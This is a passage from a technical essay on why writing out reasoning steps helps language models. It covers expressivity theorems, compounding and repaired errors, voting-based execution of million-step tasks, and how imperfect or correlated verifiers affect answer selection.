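XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, and OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. If the ends of the row are joined, 48 rounds of rule 15 move the starting pattern 48 places along, which the models learned quickly. They made no progress on rule 30 but kept improving on rule 54 as they used more computation. Rules 30 and 54 are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither the amount of computation nor the length of the program determines whether the result is worth learning.

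How random rule 30 looks also depends on how much the observer has to compute at once. When Finzi and colleagues ran it for only 8 rounds, a transformer learned to predict the outcome as well as theory allows. Anyone who wrote out all 48 rows one at a time would find each row easy to compute.

### Where the processing function comes from

Nottingham, a blogger, defends the data processing inequality against examples like these by arguing that information enters through the choice of processing function. Two other critics of the theorem, Pimentel and Cotterell, consider numbers scattered around an unknown average and show that subtracting the average makes them more useful. But someone has to know the average to subtract it. Nottingham makes a similar point about decryption. A program that tries every key produces mostly gibberish, and recognising the real message requires knowledge of the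 language. Someone also has to learn how to decrypt. Nottingham has no training in the field and is very unsure of the argument.

The objection holds for the unknown average, because the function brings in a fact that the data did not contain. It is weaker for decryption. Xu and colleagues compare the same reader before and after decryption, and this reader knows the language both times, so that knowledge can't explain the difference. The decryption procedure is additional information, but it is short and works on every message. Similarly, a page of instructions for long multiplication lets someone work out a million products, which together provide far more usable information than the page contains.

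Nottingham is right that a language model's processing function comes from training, which sets the model's weights using vast amounts of text and often outside verdicts. The objection is strongest when each problem needs a different method, because whoever picks the right method each time is supplying information about the answers.

### Why a transformer needs to write things down

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all tokens in parallel but needs the output of the layer before it. A model with 100 layers therefore completes about 100 rounds of work in sequence before it produces a token, however long the problem is. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the network's depth limits the number of serial computations when the model writes no steps,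 and writing $T$ steps raises that number to $T$.

In a shell game with five cups and a list of a thousand swaps, each swap acts on the result of the previous one, and nobody knows a way to combine them all in a fixed number of parallel rounds. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each pass through the network only has to apply one swap.

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Theorists widely believe that the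 five-cup problem is outside TC⁰.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes before answering.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most the problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory |
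| Proportional to $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as the five cups, but nothing outside the "context-sensitive" languages |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of a million tokens, a logarithmic chain has about 20 steps. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which so few steps would help, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter limit that keeps transformers with logarithmic chains inside TC⁰. By contrast, a transformer with a polynomial chain can solve systems of linear equations, which one that answers immediately probably can't do in general.

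The proof uses the chain as a memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A transformer has no tape, so it simulates the machine by writing one token for each step. Each token records the symbol written and the direction of movement. To read the current symbol, the transformer adds up the past movements to find the machine's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. With $t$ tokens it can simulate $t$ steps.

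This construction uses a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention averages equally over the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine, given a chain of unlimited length. The claim that written steps add power also depends on unproved conjectures. When Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ and P are different classes, although few theorists expect them to be the same.

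These theorems concern the best possible settings of a network's weights. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* reports that researchers warn a real model may never learn those settings. The negative results show only that no transformer solves every case of a problem, so a transformer may still do well on the cases people care about.

The simulation needs no evaluator when the simulated program just follows a rule, such as tracking the cups. But a Turing machine can also run a program that proposes answers and tests them, and a transformer with a long enough chain can simulate that program too. The theorems show that writing out a chain makes serial work possible, whether or not the work includes checking.

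### Joining facts that the model learned separately

Even a two-step question can be hard for a model to answer directly if its subject and answer never appeared together in the training data. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's country pages name capitals and its city pages describe climates, but a country page rarely describes the climate of the capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned about Paris to answer the question.

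In general, let $A$ affect $C$ only through $B$. A learner who has seen $A$ with $B$, and $B$ with $C$, can work out the missing relation:

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

Suppose each variable is 0 or 1 and matches the one before it 90% of the time. Then $C$ matches $A$ 82% of the time. A learner who has never seen $A$ and $C$ together might guess 50%. If the learner also underestimates both links at 70%, chaining them gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, which is still too low but closer to 82% than the 50% guess. Prystawski and colleagues prove more generally that reasoning through the variables in between always has a lower bias than predicting directly when the variables form a chain, training shows only neighbouring pairs, and the learner's estimates lean toward a uniform guess.

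They then tested small transformers on richer data. They created ten networks of 100 linked variables and trained a separate model on a million samples from each. In most training conditions, each sample included only a small cluster of variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. The researchers had each model estimate the probability of one member of such a pair given the other.

Models trained on clusters of variables that influenced one another predicted better when they generated intermediate variables first than when they answered directly. They did about as well choosing these variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Generating irrelevant variables did not help. The advantage also largely disappeared when the models had seen nearly all variables together in training, and models trained on clusters of unrelated variables had no reliable relationships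 to reason through.

Reasoning also reduced the amount of training data needed. A model trained on local clusters of variables, which generated its own reasoning steps, closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw all the variables in training, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well by direct prediction.

The models received no feedback while they generated the variables, and the researchers averaged ten samples for each question without filtering them. This is good evidence that a closed chain can improve an answer without an external evaluator. However, the models had already learned from the data which variables tend to appear together, and in these networks those were also the useful variables to try next. In mathematical problems, what tends to appear together is often a less reliable guide to what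 to try next.

Several theoretical papers study how much training data step-by-step reasoning saves. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Multi-Step Reasoning*, from 2025, proves that for a broad class of tasks built from smaller ones, a model that maps questions directly to answers needs exponentially more examples than one that reasons in steps. It attributes this to mutual information between input and output, which it says can be exponentially larger when it passes through reasoning steps. That wording is easy to misread, because the mutual information is fixed for a given distribution of inputs and correct outputs, however a solver gets from one to the other. Steps can only change how much of it a learner recovers.

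Worked examples in training help for a related reason. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) treats an example with $T$ written steps as $T$ ordinary labelled examples, one for each step. In *CoT Information* (2025), the number of examples a learner needs depends on how readily the working exposes a wrong rule. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and only the working reveals the mistake. Someone has to supply correct working during training, so these benefits don't show that a model can produce such working on its own.

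### Measuring the gain from each step

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measured how much each step of a real chain contributes. They trained a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from the chain so far. If the supervisor gives the correct answer a higher probability after reading step $j$ than before, that step has a positive information gain:

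$$\text{gain}_j=\mathbb E[\log \hat p(Y\mid X_j)]-\mathbb E[\log \hat p(Y\mid X_{j-1})]$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $X_j$ is the chain up to step $j$, and $\hat p$ is the supervisor's estimate. Ton and colleagues present the gain as an estimate of conditional mutual information, but in practice it is closer to usable information, with the supervisor as the reader. Their arithmetic test shows the difference. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, two numbers $x$ and $y$ below 100,000 and asked for $3x$, then $2y$, then $3x+2y$. The two numbers determine the answer, so a reader with unlimited computation would gain nothing from any step. The supervisor's gain was 0.67 from the first step, 0.24 from the second and 0.027 from the third.

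Llama was right on 80% of the first steps, 98% of the second and 42% of the third. Ton and colleagues therefore read the low gain on the third step as a sign that the model was failing at the addition. The gain can also be low because the supervisor can already add $3x$ and $2y$ and so learns little from seeing the sum. The supervisor was another copy of Llama-3-8B with extra training, so it may have had some of the same trouble with addition.

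They ran a more controlled experiment on school math problems, making GPT-4 do every multiplication wrongly and all other operations correctly. Multiplication had a gain of 0.026, while addition, division and subtraction each had a gain of about 1. A rival method, which predicts from the steps so far whether the final answer will be correct, flagged multiplication as faulty but also, incorrectly, subtraction. The researchers had arranged the data so that subtraction appeared only in solutions with a faulty multiplication.

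The most natural data came from PRM800K, a collection of solutions to competition problems in which people labelled each step. Correct steps had an average gain of 0.168, incorrect steps 0.058, and neutral steps −0.011. True conditional mutual information can't be negative, so the last figure is another sign that the measure depends on the supervisor. The method detected individual errors only moderately well, with 74% accuracy on a balanced set of correct and incorrect steps.

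The supervisor learned from correct answers, so the measurement relies on outside information about which answers are correct. But the models wrote their chains without seeing the supervisor's predictions, and their correct steps still made the answer easier to predict.

### An execution task, worked by hand

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses 7 × 26 as an example of a problem that a chain can break into elementary operations. It allows products of single digits, multiplication by 10, and addition. Four lines are enough:

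7 × 2 = 14
14 × 10 = 140
7 × 6 = 42
140 + 42 = 182

To calculate the usable information, suppose the question is always 7 times a two-digit number, with all 90 numbers equally likely. The answer then carries $\log_2 90$, or about 6.5 bits. A reader tries to do the remaining operations mentally, with a 50% chance of completing each one, and guesses randomly among the 90 products after losing track. With $r$ operations left, the reader completes them all with probability $q=0.5^r$. Including correct guesses, the probability of reaching the right answer is $q+(1-q)/90$. The usable information is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of this probability to 1/90, or $\log_2(1+89q)$ bits.

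| Last line on the page | Operations left | Chance of the right answer | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 26 | 4 | 7% | 2.7 bits |
| 7 × 2 = 14 | 3 | 13% | 3.6 bits |
| 14 × 10 = 140 | 2 | 26% | 4.5 bits |
| 7 × 6 = 42 | 1 | 51% | 5.5 bits |
| 140 + 42 = 182 | 0 | 100% | 6.5 bits |

Each line adds roughly one bit for this reader. For a reader with unlimited computing power, the figure is 6.5 bits in every row, including the first. The writer never compares two candidates, rejects a line or asks whether the result looks plausible, so the usable information rises without any evaluator. The example assumes that every line is correct. If the writer wrote 48 for 7 × 6, the same procedure would give 188.

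### Why search is different

The reverse task is to find the prime factors of 8,051. One approach is trial division, which means dividing by each prime in turn. The twenty-third prime, 83, divides evenly and gives 8,051 = 83 × 97. Every step follows from a rule, so trial division turns the search into an execution task. But the rule includes a simple evaluator, because the solver must check each remainder and stop when it is zero. The method would also take far too long for numbers with hundreds of digits.

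Most lines of a blind search add very little information. Suppose exactly one of a million candidates solves a problem and all are equally likely. The first failed test leaves 999,999 candidates and adds about 0.0000014 bits about which one is right. It takes half a million failures to gain one bit, which the multiplication gained in about one line.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't remove this difficulty. A chain of polynomial length can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, but for many search problems people know only how to check a solution quickly, not how to find one quickly. Theorists used to gauge how hard such problems are with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that some take exponential time in the worst case. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so it can no longer support that conclusion.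 But the refutation does not by itself provide polynomial-time methods, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far too slow to use.

A well-chosen step can save nearly all of this work. If each question rules out half of the remaining candidates, about 20 questions are enough to search a million. In the factoring problem, a solver might notice that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so it equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). That takes two lines instead of 23 divisions. The rules of arithmetic guarantee that both lines are correct, but they don't determine which idea to try first. A solver who starts by comparing 8,051 with a nearby square already has some sense, from teaching or experience, of which ideas are worth trying.

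## Whether errors build up faster than they are repaired

A longer chain gives a model more steps to work through a problem, but also more chances to make a mistake. The best-known argument that mistakes build up faster than models repair them is in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), Yann LeCun's slides for a lecture at Harvard. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded that language models that write one token after another are "doomed".

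### The compounding argument

Suppose that each new token has probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, independently of the others, and that nothing later can bring the text back. The probability that a text of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.01$, that is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun said the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign".

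The same formula can support a more cheerful conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to $s$, given a step accuracy of $p=1-e$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that barely shows on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long. But unless the per-step error rate $e$ is zero, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail.

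Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error is recoverable.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the error rate is not constant across tokens, because only 5% to 10% are "key" tokens that depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. If every token had a 1% error rate, a 1,000-token text would be fully correct 0.004% of the time. If only 90 key tokens had that error rate and the others were always right, it would be fully correct 40% of the time. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, the chance of a fully correct text still decays exponentially, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. The decay is slower than exponential only if the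 number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, since even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of decisions, but they have not fitted their model to data.

Independence matters because an average can combine very different cases. Suppose a model never errs on half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it gets 57% of 100-step chains and 50% of 1,000-step chains right.

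The third assumption is the most disputed. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a LessWrong post, one critic of LeCun's argument pointed out that a model can correct a wrong answer after writing it, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. A defender of LeCun answered that imitation is the deeper problem, because human text rarely contains mistakes like the model's, and each mistake takes the model further from the kind of text it was trained to continue. The defender calculated that typical model text becomes exponentially less probable than typical human text of the same length as the length increases. The post's author replied that improbable text need not be wrong, just as a new person's life can differ from everyone else's and still make sense.

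The defender also said that a model would stay coherent if its training included enough examples of its own mistakes followed by corrections, but doubted that anyone could ever collect enough of them. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem, because the model practises on its own attempts, including its mistakes, and nobody has to write the corrections.

### Adding repair

Miranda proposes a rival model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a chain that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and one that is off track returns with probability $r$. If $q_t$ is the chance of being on track after $t$ steps, then

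$$q_{t+1}=(1-e)\,q_t+r\,(1-q_t).$$

Over time this settles where losses and repairs balance, at

$$q^*=\frac{r}{e+r}.$$

With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.2$, the chain is on track about 95% of the time however long it runs. Setting $r=0$ gives LeCun's formula again.

| Chance of repair per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9% |
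| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 95% |

Assuming a constant $r$ is probably too optimistic. A solver who catches a wrong digit on the next line only has to fix one line, but one who catches it 500 lines later may have to redo every step that used it.

Repair can also do damage. Suppose that at each step there is a further probability $a$ that a model raises a false alarm and changes correct work into incorrect work. The long-run figure becomes

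$$q^*=\frac{r}{e+a+r}.$$

With $e$ and $r$ as before, it falls to 91% for $a=0.01$, 77% for $a=0.05$ and 49% for $a=0.2$. Even $a=0.01$ doubles the number of new errors, because most of the work a checker looks at is correct and so can trigger false alarms.

A few procedures correct errors without a step to detect them. To find the square root of 2, one can start with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replace it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. Someone who miscopies 1.5 as 1.6 gets 1.425 next and then 1.4143, close to the true 1.4142. The rule uses the number 2 at every step, so repeating it brings any positive guess toward the answer.

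Most reasoning lacks this property. If a proof uses a false lemma, the later steps don't make the lemma true. To fix wrong work more often than it spoils right work, a model needs some signal that differs between the two, and that signal is an evaluator. The value of $r$ is the fraction of wrong states the model notices times the fraction of those it correctly fixes. A model that notices half of its wrong states and correctly fixes 40% of those has $r=0.2$.

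A model's check of its own work can fail in the same place as the work itself. LeCun's defender had GPT-4 play chess with instructions to check that each move was legal. Well into the game, the model lost track of the position, chose to capture with a rook that was no longer on the board, and declared the move legal. Experiments can measure how often models do detect their own mistakes.

### The process-collapse theorem

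Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, a paper from February 2026, argues that a single long line of reasoning must eventually collapse even when there is nothing to search for. Liao measures a chain's "decision advantage" $\rho$, which is the probability of the right conclusion minus the probability of its negation, given the model's current state. The theorem says that after $L$ steps

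$$\rho_L\le\rho_0\,\eta^L,\qquad \eta<1.$$

The advantage therefore falls below any chosen threshold $\tau$ by a critical length of

$$L^*=\frac{\ln(\rho_0/\tau)}{-\ln\eta}.$$

If the advantage starts at 0.9, the threshold is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.99, the critical length is 219 steps.

Liao lists four background conditions:

- The model's state can hold only a limited amount of information.
- Every step adds some noise.
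- The chain follows a single path, without branching, backtracking or resets.
- No outside signal removes the accumulated uncertainty.

The proof rests on a further assumption, called contraction. It concerns the difference between the states of two sets of runs, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. The assumption is that every step shrinks this difference by at least a factor of $\eta$. Exponential decay follows almost immediately. Liao says explicitly that the paper assumes contraction and does not derive it from how language models work.

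As with the data processing inequality, an ordinary reasoning model doesn't meet this condition, because it keeps its prompt and everything it has written. The model may use earlier lines less well as the text grows, but that is a loss of usable information, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that loss to be exponential. Reasoning models also backtrack in their written reasoning, and programming agents run tests. The closest match is again an agent that keeps only a summary of its work, provided it also has no tests to run and cannot backtrack. Liao leaves tools, external memory and teams of agents outside the theorem's scope.

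Liao's experiments give the theorem little support. In one, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-4o explored rooms in a text game. Agents explored more when a program periodically reset them and stopped them from repeating moves. But Liao stored each model's reply for a given room and set of actions and reused it whenever that combination recurred. An agent that returned to a room could therefore repeat its earlier choice and keep looping, however short its history. The ban on repeated moves would also have helped even if there had been no decay.

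In a synthetic test more relevant to evaluators, an agent must find one exact sequence of actions and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. With four possible actions and ten steps, there are about a million sequences. If a landmark confirms that the first five steps are right, the agent faces two searches of 1,024 sequences each. Liao presents landmarks as a way to break up a long path, but each landmark is also an external check on the steps so far.

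### What models do after their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues measured errors on a pure execution task, which required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In the basic version, the model received one word per turn and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the first two totals are 88 and 57.

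All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer directly. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs, so the difficulty was mainly keeping the total up to date.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model properly updated an already wrong total. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

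Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. This drop almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. But these large models also became less accurate when the history contained errors, and accuracy fell further as the injected error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They suggest that because a model is trained to produce the most likely continuation, mistakes in its history make further mistakes more likely.

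Self-conditioning makes repair harder, because a model becomes less reliable after making an error, just when it needs to correct it. It does not lower the chance of success given by LeCun's formula, which already counts a chain as lost at the first error.

The Qwen3 models in thinking mode, by contrast, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the injected error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the setup deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, so the result shows that they resist old mistakes but not that they can find them.

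Simpler remedies helped less. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when they wrote out their steps. Asking them to recheck the total at every turn helped at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks themselves. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because the latest total contained everything needed for the next one.

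The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add within a single response while staying at least 80% accurate. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried could add no more than six. With it, DeepSeek's R1 passed 100, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 9,800 steps. The true error rate may have been higher if the model corrected some errors along the way.

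Later experiments suggest that the buildup of errors depends partly on how a system stores its intermediate state. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models tracked a changing state through 100-turn dialogues. Accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when the models kept the full history, but held up when a solver replaced the history with a verified summary. The summary was shorter and guaranteed to be correct, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped more. Length alone can do harm. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance fell even when the added text was only blank space.

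### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided long histories. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

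MAKER made a separate call to the model for every move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled several replies and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

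$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

where $k$ is the required lead. With 99% accurate votes, a lead of three gives a 34% chance of completing all million moves, and a lead of four gives 99%. With 99.9% accurate votes, a lead of three is already enough for 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

MAKER also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from confused reasoning. The error rate was around 0.1% for short replies but about 10% for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. Using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, MAKER made every move correctly.

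During the run, the system had no access to the correct moves. It evaluated each move by comparing repeated answers from the same model and filtering them for length and format. A simple program counted the votes, but the result depended only on what the model had written, so this was closer to an internal evaluator than an external one. Beforehand, the researchers had supplied the strategy, divided the task into single moves, and used known correct moves to choose the model and the required voting lead. MAKER is therefore strong evidence that a model can carry out a very long execution task without an outside check on each step, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can discover a strategy.

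Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly on running sums. Their result probably differs from MAKER's because their voters all read the same growing history, while MAKER's voters started afresh at every move. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, an algorithm that computes a fixed-length fingerprint of a file. It made 196 dependent tool calls and used repeated sampling on individual arithmetic operations. If each call were 99% accurate and no errors were repaired, only 14% of such runs would succeed.

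Voting fails when a model usually makes the same mistake. If each vote is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of the right answer to 23%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a row. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most of them but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Because each call received only the current position, a wrong move accepted by vote was permanent.

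Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by having the model look ahead when its first answers disagreed. It wrote out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, so that a bad move might produce a visible contradiction. The system then took a vote among these longer attempts. On the 13-piece puzzle, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero with ordinary voting to 76%. With 15 pieces, GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 100%. The extra check starts only if the first answers disagree, so it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Different models tended to struggle with different moves, so a vote among several models might catch some of these mistakes.

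Votes are also easy to count in these puzzles because two correct answers are identical. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing steps like these from "insights", in which a model proposes a plan or an idea. Two good ideas for a proof may be completely different, and an idea that is proposed often may still fail. In preliminary tests on multiplying large numbers, they had some agents propose ways to divide the problem and others vote on the proposals. The voters had to judge which proposal was better, because counting matching answers was no longer enough.

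## How much an evaluator can contribute

Voting selects the answer a model gives most often, whereas an evaluator that judges each answer on its merits can pick out a correct one that appears just once. The simplest method, called best-of-N selection, is to generate N answers independently and keep the one the evaluator rates highest.

### Generating and selecting

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try. Eight independent tries all fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so at least one of them is right 83% of the time. Picking one of the eight at random still gives only a 20% chance of being right, but a perfect checker raises that chance to 83%.

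An evaluator that chooses one of N candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits, because its choice can be recorded as a number from 1 to N. For eight candidates, the limit is 3 bits. These bits measure how far selection can shift the model's output, and they need not carry information about any unobserved fact. In arithmetic, for example, the question already determines which candidate is right.

Selecting from N attempts can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is on a single try, because the answer must be among the attempts to be selected. This limit is severe when right answers are rare. If a model writes a correct proof once in a million tries, even a perfect evaluator choosing among eight attempts will find one only about eight times in a million.

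An evaluator can contribute much more if it also judges intermediate steps. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Without checks on those steps, it completes the proof about once in a million tries. If a reliable evaluator checks each step before the model continues, the model needs two tries per step on average, or 40 altogether. The evaluator supplies about one bit at each step, or about 20 bits over the whole proof. But a partial proof is often harder to judge than a complete one, because a step can be valid and still not help complete the proof.

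### When the checker makes mistakes

Real checkers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a simple rule for the effect. If a checker accepts a fraction $\beta$ of right answers and a fraction $\alpha$ of wrong ones, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

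Take a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so that the ratio is four. An answer with a 20% chance of being right has odds of 1 to 4. One acceptance makes the odds even, or 50%. An acceptance from another, independent checker of the same quality makes them 4 to 1, or 80%. Counting 1,000 candidates gives the same results:

| Candidates remaining | Right | Wrong | Share right |
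|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one check | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| After another check with independent errors | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| After another check that copies the earlier verdict half the time | 144 | 96 | 60% |
| After another check with the same errors | 160 | 160 | 50% |

A second check that makes the same errors as the first accepts the same 320 answers, so it adds nothing. Using two independent checks also has a drawback, because together they reject 72 of the 200 right answers.

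The checker's mistakes also limit how much extra tries help. If the model makes eight tries and picks at random among the answers the checker accepts, it is right 48% of the time, compared with 83% with a perfect checker. Even with unlimited tries, it would be right only 50% of the time, because half of the accepted answers are wrong.

Aksu considers a solver that is right 55% of the time. Five independent checks, each with a ratio of four, raise its reliability above 99.9%, whereas majority voting would need about 1,400 tries. The comparison depends on the five checks being independent, which is hard to get from a single model.

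### Checks that share blind spots

Aksu also proves an information ceiling for verifiers. If several verifiers base their verdicts on the same evidence, no combination of them can be more reliable than the best possible decision from that evidence. This is the data processing inequality applied to verdicts. Aksu concludes that repeated checking helps only when each check adds new, independent evidence.

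That conclusion is too strong for mathematics. The problem and the proposed answer already determine whether the answer is right, so the best possible decision is always correct, and the ceiling leaves plenty of room for improvement. In the earlier example, 347 × 26, the product must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. It must also leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 9, because 347 leaves 5, 26 leaves 8, and 5 × 8 = 40 leaves 4. The wrong answer 9,032 passes the last-digit test but fails the remainder test, and 9,013 does the opposite. Both tests use only the question and the proposed answer, yet each catches mistakes that the other misses. A further check is useful if it makes different errors from the earlier ones, and a different method can achieve that without new evidence.

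In the preprint *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, Brilliant (2026) supposes that a model's mistakes in solving and in checking have a common cause, called a blind spot. If the model's verdicts depend on correctness only through its blind spots, any number of self-critiques provides no more information about correctness than a description of those blind spots would.

Repeated approval can create false confidence when the verdicts aren't independent. If the 80/20 checker repeats its verdicts exactly and accepts an answer ten times, someone who treats those acceptances as independent evidence would put the odds that the answer is right at 262,144 to 1, when they are really even. If the checker accepted 99% of wrong answers, a single acceptance would provide at most 0.014 bits, compared with 2 bits from the 80/20 checker.

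Brilliant limits the scope of this result, stating, "We do not claim all self-evaluation fails". Anyone can define blind spots after the fact to fit the failures, so the theorem predicts nothing unless someone specifies them in advance. The theorem also assumes that the checker learns nothing more about correctness by going back to the problem. A model can break that assumption by recomputing a product another way. The assumption also does not hold for proof checkers and program tests.

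How much real models' errors overlap is a matter for measurement. Brilliant cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Overlap of this kind makes committees less valuable. By Aksu's formula, $n$ voters whose errors have correlation $\gamma$ are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

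independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

### Why a model can judge its own answers

An evaluator may be able to help even if it has the same training and prompt as its generator, because checking an answer can take much less computation than finding one. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, whereas finding those factors by trial division took 23 steps. Similarly, anyone can check a completed sudoku by reading along the rows, columns and boxes, but filling in a hard one takes search. Theorists believe that this difference is fundamental for many problems, but nobody has proved it.

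A language model can score a given response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding the most probable response can be much harder. Huang and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, so a fast general method for it would also quickly solve a wide range of notoriously difficult search problems.

A model can fail to produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it begins an answer with "Since" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "Since", it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After "Let", it writes one particular continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most probable next word produces an answer that starts with "Since" and misses the most probable answer.

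An easier way to check an answer helps only if the model knows it. A well-known shortcut for checking a matrix product is to multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector and compare the results, although Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, say that a matrix product, unlike a sudoku, has no shortcut for checking. A model that instead recomputes the whole product has to repeat all the work and may well repeat its mistake.

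### Measuring the generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a measurement. The generation-verification gap is the improvement available when a verifier, which may be the same model, filters or reweights a model's answers:

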